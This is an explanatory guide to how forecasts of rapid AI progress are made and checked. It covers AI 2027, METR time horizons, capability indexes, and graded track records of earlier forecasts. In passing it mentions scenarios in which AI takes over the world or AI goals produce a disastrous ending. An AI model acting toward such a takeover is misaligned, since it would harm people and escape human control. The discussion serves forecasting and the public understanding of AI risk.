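# Forecasts of rapid AI progress: how they are made and how non-specialists can assess them

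## What a scenario forecast is and what it measures

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, offered as a prediction and not only as an illustration. Since 2021 several writers have used the form to describe how AI could match or surpass human experts within a few years. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable assistants of mid-2025 to superhuman AI.

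In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, again said it expects the decisive step, an AI that can take over AI research, in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the statement in his newsletter thezvi, puts the chance of this somewhat under half. Other informed people expect the same change to take decades. The disagreement matters in practice because a ministry drafting a law to take effect in 2029 has to act on one view or the other, if only by default.

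### Predictions, scenarios, targets and recommendations

A prediction attaches a probability to something that anyone can later check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. That was her middle estimate; she put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. By early March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, compared with about five for the best model in January, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

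A scenario combines many such claims into a story. Writing one forces forecasters to say specifically what happens next, which lets readers find the step they doubt. But the whole story is far less likely to come true than any single claim in it. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept this and describe their scenario as one of many possible futures, so it is fairer to judge it by its overall course and pace than by its details.

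A target is what a company is trying to do. *AI 2027* cites both predictions and a target in its introduction. It reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted human-level AI within five years, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said his company is aiming for superintelligence. Altman's statement of that target is good evidence of where OpenAI will spend its money, but much weaker evidence of when, or whether, it will succeed.

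A forecast is different from a recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that *AI 2027* is not a recommendation and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. In November 2026 the same group did recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A reader may accept the forecast date and oppose the pause, or think the date unlikely and still favour a pause because they consider even a 10% chance too high.

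### Dates as probabilities

A single year is a poor summary of what a careful forecaster believes. Suppose that she spreads her expectations for some milestone like this:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later | 47% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely date, is 2027, provided that no single later year has more than 20%. The median, the date with half the probability before it, falls in 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because the technology can't arrive earlier than today but could be delayed for decades. Although this forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year, they give an 80% chance to its being some other year.

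*AI 2027* prompted this confusion. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

If 2027 passes without the milestone, the forecaster removes the first row of the table and rescales the rest, so that 2028 now holds about 19% and the total by the end of 2030 is only 41%. Her median has moved beyond 2030 even though she has not changed her mind about anything. A forecast date that moves a little later each year therefore does not prove that the forecasting was bad, though a long run of such delays should count against the original spread of probabilities.

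Many forecasts in this field are also conditional, meaning they apply only if a stated condition is met. The November 2026 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. To turn it into a plain forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely that condition is. For example, with invented numbers, if the milestone has a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 70%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, which makes the milestone slightly less likely than not. If governments or companies do slow down, a missed date doesn't test the conditional forecast.

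### The ladder of milestones

A forecast date must refer to a clearly defined event, and "human-level AI" is too vague, so the AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the lowest, the Automated Coder, as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A higher milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The three forecasters also call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term other people use for much less capable AI. The highest milestone is superintelligence, which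 is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

An AI that can do AI research can help build its successor, so the forecasters expect the later milestones to follow quickly once a company reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher. They call this supposed period, in which each advance speeds up the next, an intelligence explosion.

Why define the two lower rungs by what a company would do? A test score covers only the tasks that somebody thought to put in the test, and models soon reach the top of most tests. A company that had to choose between its engineers and its AI would weigh everything at once, including the cost of checking the AI's work and the odd jobs that no test contains. Success varies a great deal from job to job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, succeeded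 in 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and in 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. No one score captures that spread. (TED-AI and superintelligence are different, since their definitions compare the AI directly with human experts. But they too cover nearly all cognitive work and not a fixed test.)

The drawback is that no company actually faces the choice, so outsiders cannot observe it. OpenAI has published some partial evidence from a survey of its researchers. It asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. With an Automated Coder, the corresponding answer for software engineers would be 100%. The question was hypothetical and researchers answered it about their own teams, so the survey is a rough gauge at best, but it suggests that the milestone was still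 some way off in the autumn of 2026.

### How METR measures the time horizon

Forecasters can't observe the milestones in advance, so they extrapolate from something they can measure. Most rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

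The procedure starts with people. METR has humans with relevant expertise do a set of software and reasoning tasks and records how long they need. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. For each model METR plots success against the human time on a logarithmic scale and fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour, which matters to anyone who wants to hand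 over work without checking it.

METR's own summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the time a task takes a person strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. It suggests that this is because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. A twelve-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI works. It does not mean that the AI can do whatever a person does in a day and a half, because it applies only to METR's kind of task.

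The first five rows below come from METR (2026), which released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks, in January. The last row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
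| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. METR also warns there that it may measure some models late or not at all, so the newest point on its chart may not represent the strongest existing model.

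### How fast the horizon grows

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is the usual way to state the pace, and small differences in it compound quickly. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. Growing from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take between seven and eight doublings, which is over four years at the slower pace and about two and a half at the faster.

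A large change in the time horizon required for a milestone may move its forecast date by only a few months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the four-month doubling time he uses. Some forecasters assume superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If they are right, extrapolating at a steady four-month doubling time gives too late a date.

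METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Version 1.1 gives 196 days over the full period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so changing the start date alone more than halves the result. The choice of tasks also matters. The old suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024, and the new one shortened this by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for recent models. Kokotajlo estimated four months from much the same data, and his colleague Lifland estimated four and a half. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

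*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong that autumn, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains unresolved.

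Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, the best models went from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, so they crossed the easier range in that period. A doubling time fitted to those years probably overstates the underlying progress, which is some reason to prefer estimates based on later models.

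### Where the measurement runs out

The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and by early 2026 METR had too few that models failed. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and METR treats readings above 16 hours on its tracker as unreliable. Claims of a sudden acceleration or a slowdown in 2026 are therefore weak if they rest on this chart alone.

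METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

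That result bears on an older objection that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and the human times came from a small and biased sample of people. METR itself had listed the main ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Kwa and colleagues had also found that AI models did worse on messier tasks.

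Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured in human time, and a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. OpenAI reports that its agents also complete longer tasks, but less reliably. In October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. A METR horizon is therefore not a reliable guide to the length of job that an office can delegate. Naam thinks that the horizon's growth rate carries over to real work no better than its level does.

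### Capability indexes

When models reach the ceiling of one test, forecasters can turn to a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests and add harder benchmarks as models reach the ceiling of old ones. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers unreleased models. In its November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR used the AECI to estimate whether progress there had sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes that investigation at length.

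Index points are harder to interpret than hours of human work, and a five-point gain may not represent the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Forecasters therefore convert points into task lengths. Naam gives the rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had measured, so ten points would mean a task four times as long. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in this way to estimate that the strongest available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate extends the rule beyond the range in which METR's version 1.1 tasks could confirm it.

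## Two earlier forecasts that can now be checked

Time horizons and index scores measure how fast AI has improved, but not how well a particular forecaster judges what comes next. To assess that, readers need forecasts whose dates have passed. Two detailed forecasts can now be checked, at least in part. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, published a forecast for 2022 to 2026, written as a history. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay arguing that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027.

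### A story written one year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could think of, then wrote 2023 as its continuation, and did the same for each year through 2026. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it, which he said most authors do.

As with any long scenario, the whole story was much less likely to come true than any one part of it, and Kokotajlo expected events to diverge from it quickly. He asked anyone who criticized him for the divergence to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

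| Year | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue covers the cost of training a model within about a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, against training costs of $100 million or more | Hit |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases because many new factories have opened | The shortage got worse | Miss |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022 | Right event, three years late |
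| 2025 | Developers care less about bigger models and more about letting models run longer before they answer | Models that reason at length, and agents built on them, became a main line of progress | Hit |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks | Businesses use agents for coding and other office work | Hit |
| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into rival territories | No such split is visible | Miss |

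In the story, the Diplomacy player of 2025 leads to the assistants of 2026. Developers train a language model on the game, learn how to make it pursue goals, and apply the same technique to everyday tasks. The real Diplomacy player, Cicero, arrived earlier than the story predicted and did not lead to a general assistant. Developers instead built agents by training models on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo correctly predicted the state of the technology in 2026 despite being wrong about how developers would reach it, which suggests that there was more than one way to do so.

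Kokotajlo discussed the results with the journalist Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He told her that he had simply asked what one could obviously do next with 2021 technology, and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Collier pointed to the chip factories and suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed. He had also predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive soon. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but he estimated that billions already did.

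The propaganda prediction is harder to grade than the table suggests. Kokotajlo said he had basically missed it, but he also thought the effect might be as large as he had feared without anyone noticing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. A prediction is no use as a test if nobody can tell whether it came true. Other statements are too vague to score. His summary of 2022, "The hype is building", could describe almost any year since. He also predicted that chatbots would come to tell a shared story about their own feelings and their place in the world, and in the interview he called this partly right and partly wrong.

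### Who did the grading

Jonny Spicer did the most systematic review, in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scored each one for correctness and for difficulty. The difficulty scale ran from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no existing trend pointed to. By his yearly counts, 19 predictions were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right and 7 were wrong. (His summary row gives 8 and 6, which is an adding mistake.)

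Kokotajlo's predictions were less accurate for later years. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were fully right, compared with five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. Every prediction that Spicer marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so none of the errors were about things experts already agreed on. Spicer also had the impression that the technical predictions did better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities.

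Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, was more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" but then listed exceptions, including the American restrictions on chip exports to China, which Kokotajlo had forecast for 2024 and which came in 2022. Alexander and Kokotajlo have an obvious stake in the verdict. Spicer has less of one, and he borrowed his scale from an earlier review of futurists.

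Careful graders can disagree about the same prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no "substantially bigger" models. Spicer counted this among the most impressive predictions, while Collier told Kokotajlo that some companies had trained bigger models that year. The word "substantially" is vague enough to allow both judgments.

The story published in *What 2026 looks like* also stops just before AI takes over the world, which is the part people most want to test. In a later note, Kokotajlo explained that his median in 2021 had been about 2029, and that his unfinished draft put the takeover in 2027. He stopped before the takeover because he found it difficult and confusing to write. He added that many readers who expected such changes to take more than 20 years had found his account of the earlier years about right. Since both he and these readers could accept that account, checking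 it does little to show whose timeline is better.

### Adding orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) was a calculation rather than a story. He measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. This let him combine trends that multiply together by adding their OOMs. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

The first trend is in the computation used to train leading models. Using figures from Epoch AI, Aschenbrenner estimated that it had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies kept spending more. The second is in algorithmic efficiency, which had also improved by about 0.5 OOMs a year as better methods let models reach the same performance with less computation. The best evidence for this comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. Estimates for language models are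 similar but less certain, partly because the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods.

Together the two trends give the growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Over the four years from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2027 the sum is

(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 OOMs, or a factor of 10⁴ = 10,000.

Aschenbrenner's headline figure is ten times higher, at 100,000. He expected 2 to 3 OOMs from computation, because investment was rising so fast, and 1 to 3 from algorithms. The total is therefore 3 to 6, and his best guess was about 5. His best guess for algorithms was 2, so a total of 5 requires 3 from computation. He called that plausible, but called 2 very likely. The difference between 4 and 5 matters because he compared the total with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at 4.5 to 6 OOMs. On the plain trend of 4, the next step would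 be slightly smaller than that.

Aschenbrenner called the third source of progress "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that stop a model from using what it has learned. Developers can let a model reason step by step, give it tools, or train it to work on one problem for hours, turning a chatbot into an agent. He cited METR tests in which the success rate of the same underlying GPT-4 model rose from 5% to nearly 40% as developers improved its later training, its tools and the software around it. He thought these gains were roughly as large as those from the other two sources, but he found them hard to express in the same unit and left them out of the sum.

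Aschenbrenner translated growth in effective compute into capabilities by comparing models with schoolchildren. GPT-2 was like a preschooler, GPT-3 like an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 like a smart high-school student, so another increase of the same size should produce a model that can do AI research like an expert. This part of the argument rests on judgement, and Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison was highly imperfect. It assumes that multiplying effective compute by the same factor always advances a model by the same amount on this scale. It also assumes that a model that passes exams like an eighteen-year-old can learn a job like one.

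The known regularities of AI training don't settle either point. As effective compute grows, models get steadily better at predicting text, and their scores on many tests rise fairly smoothly. But nobody knows what level of performance on those measures corresponds to good research. A reader could accept all of Aschenbrenner's figures and still think that expert research needs 8 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, which at one OOM a year would mean 2031, or that it needs some ability that more computation does not supply. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the assumptions behind the essay's claims needed more scrutiny.

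Aschenbrenner discussed ways he could be wrong. Companies might run out of text to train on, or the obstacles might prove harder to remove than he hoped. He also expected the pace to drop in the early 2030s, once spending on AI could no longer grow much faster than the economy, so he thought AI would probably reach the expert level within the decade, but that the wait might be long if it didn't. But he gave no probability for 2027. In some places he called that date "strikingly plausible", and in another he wrote that "we are on course" for it. If 2027 ends without such an AI, the claim that "we are on course" will have been wrong, though it could still have been reasonable to call the date plausible.

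### The dated claims against the record

Aschenbrenner's claims about electricity and money are the easiest to check. He expected the largest clusters of AI chips to need about one gigawatt in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the largest one in operation at 946 megawatts. He also expected total investment in AI to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027. Four companies alone planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That figure includes some spending on things other than AI and leaves out other investors in AI.

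His revenue forecast was less accurate. He suggested that a big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, assuming $10 billion in early 2025 and a doubling every six months. At that pace, however, a tenfold rise takes 20 months, which points to autumn 2026. Jamie Harris, in *How did Leopold do?* (2026), called this the clearest miss, since the best figure in March 2026 was about $60 billion. A reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not bad, especially with the deadline still months away. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted by Reuters. The forecast was too optimistic, but much closer than a forecast of slow growth would have been.

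Computation is harder to check because companies keep their figures secret. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project found that growth in computation was mostly on pace. But its best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group stressed that it was very unsure. If that guess is right, companies have used much of their new hardware for purposes other than larger single training runs, and Aschenbrenner's estimate of 2 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2027 looks less secure than his spending estimates.

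| Claim made in June 2024 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A one-gigawatt cluster in 2026 | 946 megawatts in September 2026 | Very close |
| $1 trillion a year of AI investment by 2027 | Four companies planned $725 billion for 2026 | On course |
| $100 billion a year in AI revenue at one big company by mid-2026 | About $60 billion at best in March 2026 | Too early |
| Training computation 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's by the end of 2027 | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Uncertain |
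| Models master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two | Models had done so by May 2026 | Hit |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026 | Open |

The last two rows show that an AI system can pass an exam and still be far from able to do a job. Aschenbrenner also wrote that AI would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. By then it had done so on many exams, but the forecast as a whole can't be scored because he did not say which tasks he meant.

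Reviewers who counted the essay's predictions reached very different totals. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Dubach (2026) counted eight confirmed predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight failed ones about politics and the economy. A long essay contains hundreds of sentences that a grader could treat as predictions, so the score depends heavily on which ones the grader picks.

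Harris instead had Anthropic's model Claude choose the key claims and judge them, with Google's Gemini criticising the results. Such verdicts call for some caution. Spicer had also tried a model as a grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, without web access. Its scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction about 2030 even though that year had not yet arrived. Harris's models were newer and could search the web, but it is still worth asking for the evidence behind each verdict.

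### How much one good record proves

If 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. A journalist who then interviews one of the 31 will find a record that looks remarkable, although it took no skill. The same selection happens whenever people remember the forecasts that came true and forget the rest.

Many wrong forecasts about AI have been forgotten in this way. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several. One person expected a model to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by the end of 2025, but the high score cited against that forecast was 37.2%. Another expected that within six months there would be a small model as good as GPT-4 that could process a practically unlimited amount of text at once.

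Aschenbrenner's essay has the same problem in reverse, because it lists several sceptics who were wrong but leaves out optimists who were wrong. He argued that a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, had trusted the trend lines and been right. One of the sceptics he listed was the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029. GPT-4 got one about two months later. Aschenbrenner's better evidence comes from forecasts recorded before the outcome was known. In August 2021 professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and the result was above the top of their range.

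The remedy is to look at all of a forecaster's predictions, including the failures. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the industry, publishes verdicts on all its predictions. Of the 59 it made from 2018 to 2024, 31 came true (53%), 8 partly came true and 20 did not. In Spicer's review, 54% of Kokotajlo's predictions were fully correct. The two percentages aren't really comparable, because the questions differed in difficulty and Kokotajlo was predicting up to three years ahead, but their similarity helps correct the impression that he got everything right.

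Forecasts are even easier to check when they come with probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made five forecasts at 80% and five at 20%, and by August its author thought one of the 80% forecasts had failed. A forecaster who gives each of five forecasts an 80% chance should expect one to fail. Neither Kokotajlo's story nor Aschenbrenner's essay can be scored this way.

Still, selection can't fully explain Kokotajlo's record. The coin-tossing example works because 1,000 people took part and each question had only two answers. Few people wrote detailed year-by-year forecasts of AI in 2021, and there were many ways to be wrong about details such as the shift from making models bigger to letting them work longer on each answer. Someone who was guessing would be unlikely to get several such details right in one short essay. But because so few people made similar forecasts, it's hard to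 say how much better he did than other well-informed people would have done.

A doubtful reader might give a 10% chance that Kokotajlo understands unusually well where AI is going, and think his results are three times as likely if he does as if he doesn't. His record would then raise her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance. If she decides that selection accounts for half of that factor of three, leaving 1.5, the chance is only about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they fit Kokotajlo's own answer when Collier asked how much his record should count: "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

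It also matters whether a correct forecast extended a trend or predicted a turning point, which requires saying when something will change and why. Dubach found that Aschenbrenner's method worked well for scaling curves and total investment but badly for politics, including elections. Kokotajlo did foresee some turning points in the technology, from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves, then to agents. But each was a next step from something that already existed. He told Collier that *AI 2027* requires more such changes, including an intelligence explosion, and that people should generally expect it to be harder to get right, even though it looks fewer years ahead.

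Kokotajlo disliked how people use the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He said economists who applied it two hundred years ago would not have believed anything that has happened since. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that no Industrial Revolution was about to happen, and Kokotajlo granted this. Such changes have been rare, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence than a record of extending trends can give. That record contains very little about whether AI can speed up its own development. Kokotajlo's closest prediction was that by 2024 AI would be helping to design chips, with a small but growing effect on the pace of hardware progress. Collier thought this was an overestimate. Kokotajlo agreed, but added that he had not put enough numbers on his predictions for anyone to say by how much.

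## AI 2027: how the scenario was written and how it has fared

Kokotajlo's 2021 story ended before AI took over AI research, but *AI 2027* covers that point and continues to 2030. The AI Futures Project, then a new non-profit, published it on 3 April 2025. Four people wrote the content: Kokotajlo; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in forecasting AI chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

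Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped to make accurate predictions and to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists payments of $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that many people talked about some sort of AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that the team wanted to fill that gap.

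### Drafts, games and reviewers

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined about six months later. As Kokotajlo had done in 2021, they wrote one period at a time without aiming for any particular ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. The first ending they finished depicted a disaster, so they added a second, more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. Lifland also said that a single ending might have made the team seem more certain than it was.

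The team also tested its ideas by running a tabletop exercise about 25 times. In this four-hour game, 8 to 14 people act out the development of AGI. Players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, just after a US company has built an AI that outperforms all human programmers. The AI Futures Project chose that moment because it is the last one in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is invaded in some, and a few have ended in a world war.

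More than 100 people commented on drafts, though the group has elsewhere said hundreds. They included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, but commenting on a draft doesn't mean endorsing it. Cotra and Mowshowitz also commented, so neither is a complete outsider when judging the group's forecasts.

Lifland described a difficulty in choosing the scenario's events. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. A scenario that always takes the most likely next step will therefore include too few drastic events. Lifland and his co-authors tried to allow for this, but he thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

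### What the calculations contributed

Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computation, timelines, takeoff (the time from automated coding to superintelligence), the goals of AI systems, and security. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. Some shaped the story more than others.

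The team did much of the computation forecast early and copied its numbers into the text. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they considered most likely. They made the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the story to 2028 or halving the speed of the takeoff would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that these two forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of the milestones. Kokotajlo has described both models as mostly a sanity check, and has said that the team would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the timelines model that 2027 was implausible.

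The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement. It was his median forecast for the arrival of AGI when the project began. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, which require an agent to plan, notice its mistakes and change course. He also thought companies had barely begun to train AI for these tasks, and he knew of no benchmark that would still be unsolved after 2027 if its trend continued. By publication, his median had moved later, and Lifland's was around 2031.

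The scenario's 2027 date didn't come from the timelines model, so a flaw in the model doesn't refute it. The model also isn't independent evidence for the date, because the people who built it already had a draft set in 2027.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 measures the speed of AI research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms, which the authors say accounts for about half of the total. The other half comes from computation, which keeps growing at its usual rate. If the two halves add up, a multiplier of m speeds up total progress by a factor of (m + 1)/2. For a multiplier of 10, this gives 5.5, close to the authors' figure of about 5.

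A high multiplier also can't last forever. If human researchers would need ten more years to reach hard limits, AI that made research 100 times faster would reach them in about five weeks.

| Date in the story | What happens | Progress multiplier | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell unreliable AI agents | – | Extrapolation |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 in its own research | 1.5 | Extrapolation |
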